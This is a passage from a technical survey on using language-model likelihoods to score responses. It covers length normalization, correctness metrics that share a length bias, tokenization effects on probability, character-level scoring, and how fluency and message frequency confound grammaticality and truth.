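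They also ran the exact search with scores divided by length. The translations' length relative to the human ones rose from 0.74 to 1.03, and BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 of beam search without any correction. Dividing by length corrected the length of the translations but did not make the scores a better guide to translation quality.

Researchers differ on which unit to divide by. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, offer the per-byte average as a standard option because it doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. To compare different models on the same text, they use bits per byte, −L / (b × ln 2), since two models may divide a document into different numbers of tokens. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reply in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, that this independence from tokenization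 doesn't matter in a multiple-choice test, where one model ranks the options for one question.

Dividing by the number of characters can also favor an answer just because it is longer. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "yes" 0.45. Counting the space in front, "no" has three characters and "yes" has four, so their log-probabilities per character are −0.231 and −0.200, and "yes" wins because it has one more letter. Gu and colleagues saw this effect on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, where some models did slightly better with the per-character score. They rightly call the improvement an accident and recommend the raw score for BoolQ.

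### Which normalization works where

For *OLMES*, Gu and colleagues compared raw likelihood, the per-token average, the per-character average and PMI on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models scored each answer as a continuation of the question, without seeing the other options. The table gives the number of models for which the leading score was the most accurate.

| Test | Most often the best score | Models out of 15 |
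|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | per-character | 15 |
| ARC, easier part (school science) | per-character | 13 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | per-character | 13 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | per-character, per-token | 7 each |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | PMI | 15 |
| ARC, harder part | PMI | 10 |
| CommonsenseQA | PMI | 8 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | PMI | 8, against 7 for per-character |
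| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | raw, per-character | 7 each |

On a tenth test, WinoGrande, the choice of score made no difference, because the scored text was identical across options and only the text before it varied. No score was best on every test. PMI did well where the right answers contained unexpected words, as in "whirlpool bath". The per-token average, probably the most familiar correction, tied for best on PIQA and was not best on any other test.

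Gu and colleagues recommend one score for each test. On average, the recommended score was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the best score for each model, but they chose their recommendations using those same results, mostly by accuracy. A score that picks more right answers is better for finding out what a model knows, but it isn't necessarily a better measure of what the model would endorse, because the analyst used the answer key to choose it.

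For strong models, showing all the options and asking for a letter helped more than any of these corrections. On the harder part of ARC, Llama 3 70B, the largest model, got 93.7% right this way, compared with 69.0% when it scored the full text of each answer with PMI. All the letters have the same length, so length has no effect. The eight weakest models, however, did little better than guessing when they chose a letter, and for them the corrected likelihood of the full answers was the only useful signal.

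In October 2026, Qian and colleagues judged scores differently, by whether they rose during training, differed clearly from chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They compared raw likelihood, the per-character average and PMI, mainly on 26 models with 2 billion parameters. The per-character average did best in every language except Spanish, but only narrowly, winning 55% of its comparisons. PMI won 66% of comparisons on distance from chance but only 18% on rising steadily with training. In three larger models, it won only 17% of comparisons on distance from chance.

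That fits the earlier finding that PMI often hurts stronger models, although three models are too few to be conclusive. Qian and colleagues also warn that a score can pass all three of their tests while measuring only a narrow ability. The two studies support the per-character average as a reasonable default for small base models, with exceptions for some tasks.

### When the average overcorrects

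Dividing by length would remove the trend if log-likelihood were proportional to length, but the start of a response often contributes more to the loss than the rest. In the "David Fincher" example, the first word accounted for three quarters of the loss. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Press and colleagues showing that tokens with little text before them are harder to predict.

Suppose the log-likelihood of a typical response falls by 3 nats at the start and then by 0.2 nats per token. The average per token for a response of m tokens is −(0.2 + 3/m), which is −0.80 for 5 tokens and −0.26 for 50. The longer response has a much higher average even though both are exactly typical for their length.

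*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model. The paper measures how the model's uncertainty changes with the length of its outputs, after rescaling both. The slopes below compare uncertainty based on the probability of the whole sequence with uncertainty based on perplexity. A positive slope means longer outputs look less certain.

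| Task | Whole sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.45 | −0.08 |
| Summarizing news articles | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| Grade-school math problems | 0.14 | −0.26 |

Averaging reversed the trend on all three tasks, and on the math problems the reversed trend was steeper than the original. Translation quality barely changed with length, so at least on that task, the trends cannot be due to longer outputs being better or worse.

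*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) gives an even clearer example, from a grammar test. It examined whether small models give more probability to the correct form of a verb, as in "the athletes admire" rather than "the athletes admires". For some verbs, the plural was one token in the models' vocabulary and the singular was two. After the early stages of training, the per-token average of the two-token singular was always higher than the score of the plural, whichever form was correct. Measured by raw sums, the models learned to tell the forms apart.

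This is probably because the second half of a split word is easy to guess. Suppose that after "the athletes", "admire" has a probability of 0.01, the first part of "admires" has 0.002, and the ending has 0.9 given the first part. The correct "admire" is more than five times as probable as "admires". But its log-probability is −4.6, while "admires" averages −3.2 over its two tokens, so the wrong form has the higher average.

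### Subtracting the trend

Vashurin and colleagues propose to fit the trend and subtract it. Let u be the uncertainty of a response, such as its negative log-likelihood. Their method, Uncertainty-LINE, takes a collection of outputs and fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length:

û = α × length + β

The corrected score is the residual, u − û, which measures how uncertain the model was compared with its other outputs of about the same length. Unlike dividing by length, fitting a line can account for a fixed amount of uncertainty that doesn't depend on length. If the line is û = 0.2m + 3, the response with 5 tokens and a sum of −2.5 has a residual of 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, and the one with 20 tokens and a sum of −4.0 has a residual of 4.0 − 7.0 = −3.0. The longer response is therefore more certain for its length. The same method can be applied to perplexity to remove any length trend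 that remains after averaging.

Length is sometimes related to quality. If a response makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to math problems were less often correct, probably because harder problems need more steps. They also found that longer summaries were slightly more faithful to the article. For such tasks, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and add that trend back to the corrected score. Fitting this line requires examples of known quality, but about 500 are enough.

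They tested the method with three open models on eight translation datasets, and with two of the models on summaries and math problems. They measured how much the average quality of the outputs improves after discarding the most uncertain ones, on a scale where random discarding gets 0 and perfect discarding gets 1. For whole-sequence probability, the correction added 0.09 to 0.18 on translation (depending on the quality metric), 0.03 on summaries and nothing on math. For perplexity, it added 0.02 to 0.05 on translation, 0.01 on summaries and 0.09 on math. It made little difference to a score based on how similar several sampled outputs are, which already depended little on length.

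The gains are smaller and less consistent when the best corrected score is compared with the best uncorrected one. For Llama 3.1 8B there was no gain on summaries, and on Finnish–English translation one of the three quality measures showed a slight loss for all three models. The method also requires a set of outputs to fit the line, and the user has to know beforehand whether quality depends on length.

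This method predicts quality better than plain division, but it is less clear that it gets closer to the model's own judgment. A residual compares a response with the others in the collection, so its value changes with the collection. When the method restores the quality trend, it adds information that came from human references or an answer key, not from the model's likelihood.

### One wrong token in a long answer

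Even with a perfect correction for length, most tokens in a long response have no bearing on whether it is right. Suppose a 200-token answer about a medicine depends on one digit in the dose. The model assigns the right digit a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.0025. Using the wrong digit lowers the response's log-likelihood by 5.9 nats, which makes the response about 360 times less likely. But it lowers the average log-likelihood per token by only 0.03, say from −0.30 to −0.33, and raises perplexity from 1.35 to 1.39. A few unusual words elsewhere in the answer could lower the average just as much.

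Dilution doesn't change the ranking of two answers that are identical except for that digit, since both are divided by 200. Dilution matters when the wording differs, or when someone uses a fixed cut-off to decide which answers to trust. The raw sum keeps the full 5.9 nats, but it is unreliable in those cases too, because nine choices between two equally good words would contribute 6.2 nats.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that dilution can hide an error almost completely when a model copies a string of zeros and ones. The proof starts from a theorem by Pasten and colleagues about transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. According to the theorem, a transformer makes almost the same predictions for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of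 their positions.

Suppose a model can correctly copy the start of an endless string at any length, always with a clear margin. If one of the first N bits is flipped and N is large, the model's predictions barely change, because one bit is a tiny fraction of the input. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

Perplexity depends on the average loss per bit. In the correct copy of the altered string, the model predicts every bit well except the flipped one. If the software never lets a probability fall below one in ten billion, that bit adds at most 23 nats to the total loss. This raises the average by at most 0.023 over 1,000 bits and 0.00023 over 100,000 bits. As the string gets longer, the average loss approaches that of the string the model copies correctly. If the model copies that string with complete certainty, the average loss approaches zero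 and the perplexity approaches a perfect 1, even though the model fails to give the correct copy of the altered string.

The result assumes that the theorem covers the network's method of representing positions, which is true of most common methods. It also assumes that the model always picks the most probable symbol and that its probabilities have a lower limit. Veličković and colleagues have a weaker result for models that sample at random. If the chance of error per bit is γ, the chance of any error in copying the original string is at most N × γ. If that bound is small and the predictions for the two strings are close enough, the model will most likely output the original string when given the altered one. Otherwise, either the theory makes no prediction or the model cannot reliably copy even the original.

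They also tried the task on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the model kept a high probability of continuing the 0s, its probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, and the two perplexities converged. The curves were noisy because the model is bad at counting and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. Long rows of 0s are also unusually hard to copy exactly. The proof shows that such failures must exist for these models, but not that they are common in ordinary answers. It does mean that a near-perfect average doesn't prove the model would give the answer itself, let alone approve of it.

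Averaging over fewer tokens would help, and Veličković and colleagues point to a method by Fang and colleagues that scores only selected tokens. But they argue that perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence, a fault unrelated to length. For example, a model that answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and is always 80% confident has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.70 nats. The less accurate model therefore has the lower, or better, perplexity.

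A model trained to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones showed a similar pattern. On strings as short as those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy across the saved versions of the model, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, far longer than any in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

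### When the measure of correctness also depends on length

Researchers often choose between such scores by how well they separate correct from incorrect answers. For open-ended answers, this requires an automatic correctness check, whose results can also depend on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that this shared dependence on length can make a poor score look good.

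Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so ranking short answers first has an AUROC of 50%. If the automatic measure wrongly marks half of the correct long answers as incorrect, short answers make up two thirds of those marked correct and only 40% of those marked incorrect. The AUROC of ranking by brevity rises to 63%, even though the answers haven't changed. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that if the measure's errors are unrelated to the score, they add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 50%, but don't favor one method over another. They also prove that if the errors and the score both depend on length, the AUROC is systematically wrong.

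They tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty on four models and four question-answering datasets, using seven measures of correctness. Several of these measures, such as ROUGE-L, count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which puts a full sentence at a disadvantage against a bare name. Others use a language model to compare the two answers. The table gives the rank correlations of the uncertainty methods' scores with answer length, correctness by ROUGE-L with a commonly used cut-off of 0.5, and correctness as judged by a language model. Higher scores mean more confidence.

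| Score | Length | ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

When ROUGE-L is used to score correctness, sequence probability is a fairly good predictor and perplexity is misleading. Both are weak predictors of the judge's scores, though perplexity is slightly better. The correlations with length explain most of this reversal, because ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.5 with length and the judge had none. They also show the overcorrection again, with longer answers looking more confident after averaging. Length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, did about as well as dedicated uncertainty methods when correctness was based on word overlap, but came last when a judge decided it.

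The judge agrees with people about which answers are correct more than ROUGE-L does. Four people checked 450 answers, and Santilli and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's agreement with each person was between 0.80 and 0.85, almost as high as the agreement among the people. ROUGE-L's agreement was 0 with the cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off raised it to between 0.45 and 0.47, but the best cut-off differed from one dataset to another. Some earlier reports that sequence probability predicts correctness may therefore have measured little more than a bias toward short answers, shared by sequence probability and the correctness measure.

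A judge that is unaffected by length can still share another bias with the score under test. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this could be a bias toward certain vocabulary or writing styles, especially when the score is the model's confidence expressed in words. They recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

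## Tokenization

The usual log-likelihood calculation covers only one sequence of tokens, but many other sequences spell the same text, so the score leaves out some of the probability that the model gives to the text. The omitted probability is usually small. A model can also learn to give a word more or less probability depending on whether its vocabulary contains the word as a single token, and this effect is harder to measure and remove.

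### One text, many token sequences

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, developers start from single bytes, find the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a large body of text, make that pair a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is as large as they want. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so it always splits the same text in the same way (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). This standard tokenization is the only one the model sees in ordinary training.

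The vocabulary allows many tokenizations of the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, which allows four tokenizations of the string "cab": cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, used the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract.

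A model can produce a text through any of these sequences, so the probability of the text is the sum

P(text) = Σ P(t), over all token sequences t that spell the text

Researchers call this sum the marginal probability. Geh and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle with many true/false variables. They also prove that finding the single most probable tokenization is NP-hard. The second proof uses a string that repeats "abc", which a small vocabulary can split only as a/bc or ab/c. The split of each "abc" sets one variable to true or false, and an artificial model gives high probability only to combinations that solve the puzzle. These results concern the worst case, so they don't establish how much probability the standard score misses for real models and ordinary text.

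Scoring only the standard tokenization usually leaves out very little of a text's probability, because training concentrates probability on standard tokenizations. But Geh and colleagues found exceptions in rare words. Gemma assigned 47% of the probability of "tongueless" to the standard tokenization, tong/uel/ess, and 52% to tongue/less. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenization had only 0.04% of the probability and another had 99.5%. The standard score is therefore 0.7 nats too low for "tongueless" and 7.8 nats too low for "Hypnopaturist".

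### How much the standard score misses

Chirkova and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the sum of a text's probabilities over all its tokenizations. They divided the text into blocks, roughly words, and picked a tokenization for each block at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives the block's possible tokenizations. They then divided the probability of the resulting token sequence by the chance of having picked it, and averaged this ratio over 30 samples. The division corrects for some tokenizations being picked more often than others.

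They tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and summarise the gap as at most 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases. The detailed results show a gap below 0.5% for eight of the 16 combinations of model and text, and just above it for two more. The gap reached 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches but was only 0.2% for BLOOM on the same kind of text.

Long, complex words seem to cause much of the gap. In Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 gave the standard tokenization more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the blocks, and less than half for only 0.7%, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

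A small percentage gap in log-likelihood can correspond to a large ratio between probabilities. At GPT-2's average on news, a text of about 600 characters has a log-likelihood of −400 nats. A gap of 0.5% is 2 nats, so the text is about seven times as probable as its standard score implies. The table applies some of the measured gaps to a text with this log-likelihood.

| Text and model | Gap | Nats missed | Factor in probability |
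|---|---|---|---|
| French, BLOOM | 0.10% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| News, GPT-2 | 0.30% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 | 0.45% | 1.8 | 6 |
| Basque, BLOOM | 1.31% | 5.2 | 190 |
| Twitter, GPT-2 | 1.56% | 6.2 | 510 |
| Transcribed speech, GPT-2 | 1.99% | 8.0 | 2,900 |

When someone compares two responses, only the difference between their gaps matters. If both scores are 2 nats too low, the comparison doesn't change. But if one response uses everyday words and the other uses technical terms or unusual names, the standard score can favor the first by a nat or more. For comparison, the wrong digit in the earlier dose example lowered the score by only 5.9 nats.

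### The advantage of being a single token

Suppose a vocabulary contains "he" and "llo" but not "hello". A perfect model would still give "hello" the right probability. If that probability were 0.01, the model could give "he" a probability of 0.02 and "llo" a probability of 0.5 after "he", which multiply to 0.01. Real models get such products wrong, and *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures by how much.

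Lesci and colleagues measured how tokenization affects a string's probability by using the order in which BPE adds tokens to the vocabulary. The developer's choice of vocabulary size, say 32,000, cuts off this ranking at an arbitrary point. The last string included and the first one left out are almost equally common, but one is a single token and the other is split into two. Comparing all words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would not isolate the effect of tokenization, because BPE selects frequent strings, which are more probable anyway. Comparing two tokenizations of the same word in one model would not work either, because the model has trained on only one of them.

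They continued the BPE procedure past the cutoff to find which strings it would have added next. They then took a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and averaged each string's log-probability over the contexts in which it appeared. Average log-probability changes gradually with rank, so they fitted a line with a jump at the cutoff and took the jump as the effect of being a single token. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else relevant changes suddenly at that rank. The estimate was stable as long as the window included at least 1,000 strings on each side.

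In a model with 57 million parameters, strings that barely made it into the tokenizer's vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, against an estimated −10.60 if they had been left out. This difference of 2.88 nats corresponds to a factor of more than 17 in probability. In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat. The effect persisted with more training. In the smallest model, it fell sharply at first and then slowly grew, even as the model's predictions improved.

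These models are tiny by current standards, and most were trained on a small, mainly English dataset. The effect shrank from the smallest model to the middle one but hardly changed from there to the largest. This is too little evidence to predict its size in a model a thousand times larger. The reported effect is also an average for strings near the cutoff, so it may be larger or smaller for a particular word.

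Summing over tokenizations would not correct this bias. If "hello" is missing from the vocabulary, no sequence in the sum contains it as one token. The sum adds the probability the model assigned to other tokenizations, but the bias concerns the probability it would have assigned to the word if it had been trained with a different vocabulary.

### Two responses with the same meaning

Suppose two replies make the same point, but the tokenizer splits three words in the second reply that have single-token counterparts in the first. If each split lowers the log-likelihood by 1 nat, the second reply loses 3 nats and looks about 20 times less probable. In the idealised speaker's formula, V × S, this loss would appear in S, the rate at which the speaker chooses this wording when it is correct. But the loss comes from the tokenizer, not from doubt about the answer or from how often people word it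 that way.

Technical terms such as "myocardial infarction" are likely to receive lower likelihoods for two reasons. They are rarer than the everyday wording, and tokenizers tend to split rare words. Frequency correction removes the penalty from splitting only if that penalty is equally large with and without the question. It may not be, since Lesci and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of strings outside the vocabulary varied much more across contexts than those of strings inside it. They also suggest that tokenization bias contributes to models' preference for short outputs and may disadvantage languages with little training text, since tokenizers usually split text in those languages into more tokens.

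A model's verdict on a response should depend less on tokenization than the response's likelihood does, because the response is then part of the prompt and the model doesn't have to predict its tokens. *Broken Tokens?* found that models perform robustly on inputs with non-standard tokenizations, though *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this varies by language. Tokenization can therefore give a response a low likelihood even when the model confidently judges it correct.

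### An average over the tokenizer's units

The per-token average adds a second problem, because the tokenizer also determines the number of tokens. The same log-likelihood of −50 nats averages −0.50 per token if the tokenizer splits the text into 100 tokens and −0.42 if it splits it into 120.

Averaging per token can reverse the effect that Lesci and colleagues measured. A string just outside the vocabulary usually becomes two tokens, so its total of −10.60 nats averages −5.30 per token, higher than the −7.72 of a single-token string. Splitting the string therefore lowers the sum by 2.88 nats but raises the average by 2.42. The same reversal occurred on a smaller scale in the previous section's grammar test, where the average favored the two-token "admires" whether or not it was correct. A few split words hardly change the average of a long response, but they can decide the ranking when answers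 are only one or two words long.

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in reading research, where psychologists use a word's negative log-probability to predict how hard it is to process. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a widely used linguistic standard splits it into "do" and "n't". Kiegeland and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the unit that suits their question and treat tokens as an implementation detail. The same argument applies to scoring responses. Dividing a response's log-likelihood by its length in bytes makes the denominator independent of the tokenizer, but the log-likelihood itself still comes from one tokenization and one vocabulary.

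### Allowing only standard tokenizations

One correction treats all probability on non-standard tokenizations as a mistake. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) set that probability to zero and divide the probability of each standard sequence by Z, the probability that the model's whole output is standard. They prove that this can only bring the model closer to the true distribution of tokenized text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement was about 1.4 bits per text, which implies that only about 40% of the texts the model generates freely are standard throughout. This is compatible with the tiny gaps on ordinary text, since one non-standard word makes even a long text non-standard, and Geh and colleagues found that most such texts were code or not in English.

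This repair does not change comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Z is the same for all of them, so dividing by it raises their log-likelihoods equally. "Hypnopaturist" would still score 7.8 nats too low relative to a word whose probability is nearly all on the standard tokenization.

Z is also hard to compute, so Vieira and colleagues tested a version that takes less computation. It rules out non-standard continuations at each step and rescales the rest. This version does change the differences between responses, by amounts that depend on how much probability it removed at each step. It predicted Wikipedia text better than the exact method for five of six models, but Vieira and colleagues still regard the exact method as correct in principle, because only it preserves the relative probabilities of standard sequences.

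### Estimating the sum

Importance sampling estimates the full sum, but it is slow and its estimates are often too low. An estimate can be right on average and still be too low in most runs if a few rarely sampled tokenizations hold much of the probability. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) showed that this method often underestimates by computing a lower bound on the total probability of the non-standard tokenizations. They added up the model's probabilities for every tokenization that splits a single token of the standard one in two, plus other short tokenizations drawn at random without repeats. Since no tokenization is counted twice, this total cannot exceed the true one. With the same number of samples, importance sampling's estimate for the non-standard tokenizations was below this bound in 52 to 83% of cases, depending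 on the model and dataset.

The new method was also up to 36 times faster on multiple-choice questions. But it gives no upper bound, so a user can't tell how much is still missing, or whether more is missing for one response than for another.

It is also unclear whether summing over tokenizations picks better answers. Geh and colleagues improved accuracy on eight of nine combinations of model and test, by 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points. However, they used separate questions to choose the number of samples that worked best, and as that number grew, the estimates approached the standard score. The gains therefore came from estimates that had not yet converged rather than from the sum itself. Pohl and colleagues ranked answers by their non-standard tokenizations alone. For the largest model they tested, Gemma 3 27B, this gave 81.1% accuracy on the ARC science questions, compared with 93.4% for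 the standard score. Non-standard tokenizations carry information about the answer, but the standard one carried more for most models and tests.

### Scoring by characters or bytes

The last repair also corrects an error where the prompt meets the response. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one" as the next token. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, a drop of 14.5 nats in log-probability. In training, the space had always been part of the token " one", so the model assigned almost no probability to "one" after a separate space.

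The remedy is to define the score over characters:

log P(response | prompt) = log P(prompt + response) − log P(prompt)

Each probability on the right is the probability that a text begins with exactly those characters, however the model tokenizes them. It includes sequences whose last token runs past the end of the string, such as " world" for a prompt that stops at "worl". The score of a complete response also includes the end marker. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that token probabilities can in principle be converted to byte probabilities without changing the distribution of texts.

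The exact calculation can take exponentially long. Even "Hello, worl" has 36,608 token sequences that cover it, so Vieira and colleagues kept only the most probable ones at each step and found that keeping more than about eight improved accuracy little. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces the computation by considering only sequences the tokenizer could have produced. These sequences differ only near the end of the string, and the method needed less than one extra token of computation per prompt on average.

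Hayase and colleagues stopped English documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B, a small open model, predict the next one. The model's loss was 6.94 bits per character when they ignored the boundary problem and 0.87 with their method, only slightly above the 0.85 for its ordinary predictions at token boundaries. In Chinese, where a token can span several words and no spaces mark safe places to stop, their method reduced the loss from 5.47 bits to 3.43.

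Their shortcut drops the probability of non-standard sequences, so it fixes the boundary but does not recover the full sum. The method of Vieira and colleagues includes those sequences but only approximates their total. Neither method changes what the model learned from its vocabulary. If training with "hello" as two tokens left the word too improbable, its probability as a string of characters will also be too low.

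## Fluency and familiarity, in the score and in the judgment

Language models give higher probability to sentences that read smoothly and express something people often say, whether or not it is true. When grading responses, many models also give higher grades to text that they can easily predict. Fluency can therefore raise both a response's likelihood and the model's grade for it, and the two may agree for that reason alone.

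### Message and form

Linguists have long distinguished probable sentences from grammatical ones. In 1957 Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which hardly anyone would have said before but which English speakers accept as well formed, unlike the same words in reverse order. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out what a model's probabilities can still reveal about grammar. They assume that a writer starts with a message and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all the ways it could arise:

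P(s) = Σ P(m) × P(g | m) × P(s | m, g)

Here m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer follows the rules of grammar and 0 if not. Each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages even though they have the same meaning.

Because errors are rare, a correct sentence gets nearly all its probability from its own message. An incorrect sentence gets most of its probability from the message of the nearest correct sentence. Suppose writers make an error with probability ε, there are K equally likely errors, and only one correct sentence is close by. Then, approximately,

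log P(correct sentence) = log P(m)

log P(same sentence with one error) = log P(m) + log(ε / K)

If 1% of sentences contain an error and there are 100 ways to go wrong, each particular error costs 9.2 nats.

Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. They share a message and differ by one error, so subtracting one score from the other removes log P(m) and leaves only the error's effect on the score. This works for strange messages as well as common ones, which is why researchers testing a model's grammar compare "Every child has studied" with "Every child have studied" rather than with an unrelated faulty sentence.

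When two sentences convey different messages, how common each message is can affect their probabilities more than grammar does. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. If they do so 100,000 times as often, a difference of 11.5 nats, and the grammatical error makes a sentence 10,000 times less probable, the faulty sentence is still ten times as probable as the correct one. A model that assigns these probabilities may still have learned the rule. GPT-2, for example, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon.

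### Testing the account

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two base models for each language. If probability reflects the message as well as grammar, the two scores in a minimal pair should rise and fall together from pair to pair, whereas grammar alone would give all ungrammatical sentences about the same very low score. The two scores did rise and fall together in both languages and with every model. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, which the researchers measured with a separate model that represents sentences as vectors.

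Native speakers had rated sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale, and the difference in rating within a pair correlated with the difference in log-probability. The second prediction is that this correlation should also weaken when the messages match less closely. It weakened in English, but the Chinese data, with only 213 pairs, showed no clear pattern.

No cut-off on probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a mixed set. Across five English datasets, none of the five scores that Hu and colleagues tried had an AUROC above 75%. When they compared each grammatical sentence with its ungrammatical counterpart, the models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time. The best scores on the mixed sentences were the per-token average and a version of it that first subtracts how common each token is, so correcting for length and word frequency recovered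 some of the benefit of comparing matched pairs.

The formulas show why mixing hurts. A correct sentence outscores an unrelated faulty one only if its message is not too much rarer, that is, if

log P(message of the correct sentence) − log P(message of the faulty one) > log(ε / K)

Suppose an error lowers a sentence's log-probability by 9.2 nats, and the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 nats. If the correct and incorrect sentences express different messages, the correct one is more probable 74% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 nats, that falls to 63%. If both sentences express the same message, the correct one is always more probable. Real models fall well short of 100%, so either they get some rules wrong or many of the published pairs don't match as closely as the theory requires.

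Hu and colleagues are responding to Leivada and colleagues, who object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one, so a model that needs the comparison lacks something people have. Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap is to be expected if probability also depends on the message, and that a fair test has to suit what the model was built to do. They are puzzled, though, that so many ungrammatical sentences get higher probabilities than grammatical ones when models almost always write grammatically. Their own formula largely explains this. Only a share ε of each message's probability goes to errors, so a model that samples from this distribution makes an error about 1% of the time. But a particular error in a very common message can still be more probable than the correct wording of a rare one.

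### A fluent falsehood and an awkward truth

The same reasoning applies to true and false answers. Suppose a learner of English writes "Capital of Australia are Canberra" and someone else writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If the model gives the message that the capital is Canberra a probability of 0.90 and the message that it is Sydney 0.02, the true message's log-probability is 3.8 nats higher. But if the missing article and the wrong verb each lower the first answer's log-probability by 4 nats, the false answer ends up 4.2 nats higher, or about 66 times as probable, even though the model puts nearly all its probability on the right city.

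An answer can be grammatical and still lose because it is awkward. "It is in Canberra that Australia has its capital" is correct English, but few people would put it that way. The framework treats each wording as a separate message, so a rare wording lowers P(m), much as it lowers S in the idealised speaker's formula.

Comparing "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with "The capital of Australia is Sydney" keeps the form constant. This removes the effect of bad grammar but does not isolate truth the way a minimal pair isolates grammar. The sentences in a minimal pair share a message, but a true statement and a false one cannot, and one may be more probable because people repeat it more often. Correcting for frequency can reduce that difference, with the limits already described.

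### Asking a model about grammar

A researcher can test a model's grammatical judgment by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences or by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. Grammar is useful for comparing these methods because linguists know which sentence in a pair is correct, and both sentences say nearly the same thing.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried this with six models. Three were versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The experiments moved step by step away from ordinary text prediction:

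- The model predicted the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" in a sentence about butterflies.
- It chose between a plausible and an implausible last word, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview".
- It judged whether a single sentence was good English.
- It saw both sentences of a minimal pair and picked the better one.

In each experiment, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and then used three kinds of prompt to ask about the same words or sentences. They might ask which word was most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities either way.

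Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included the two stronger GPT-3.5 models on the question of plausible endings. The correlation between direct and prompted scores weakened as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a rule that it fails to apply when asked about it.

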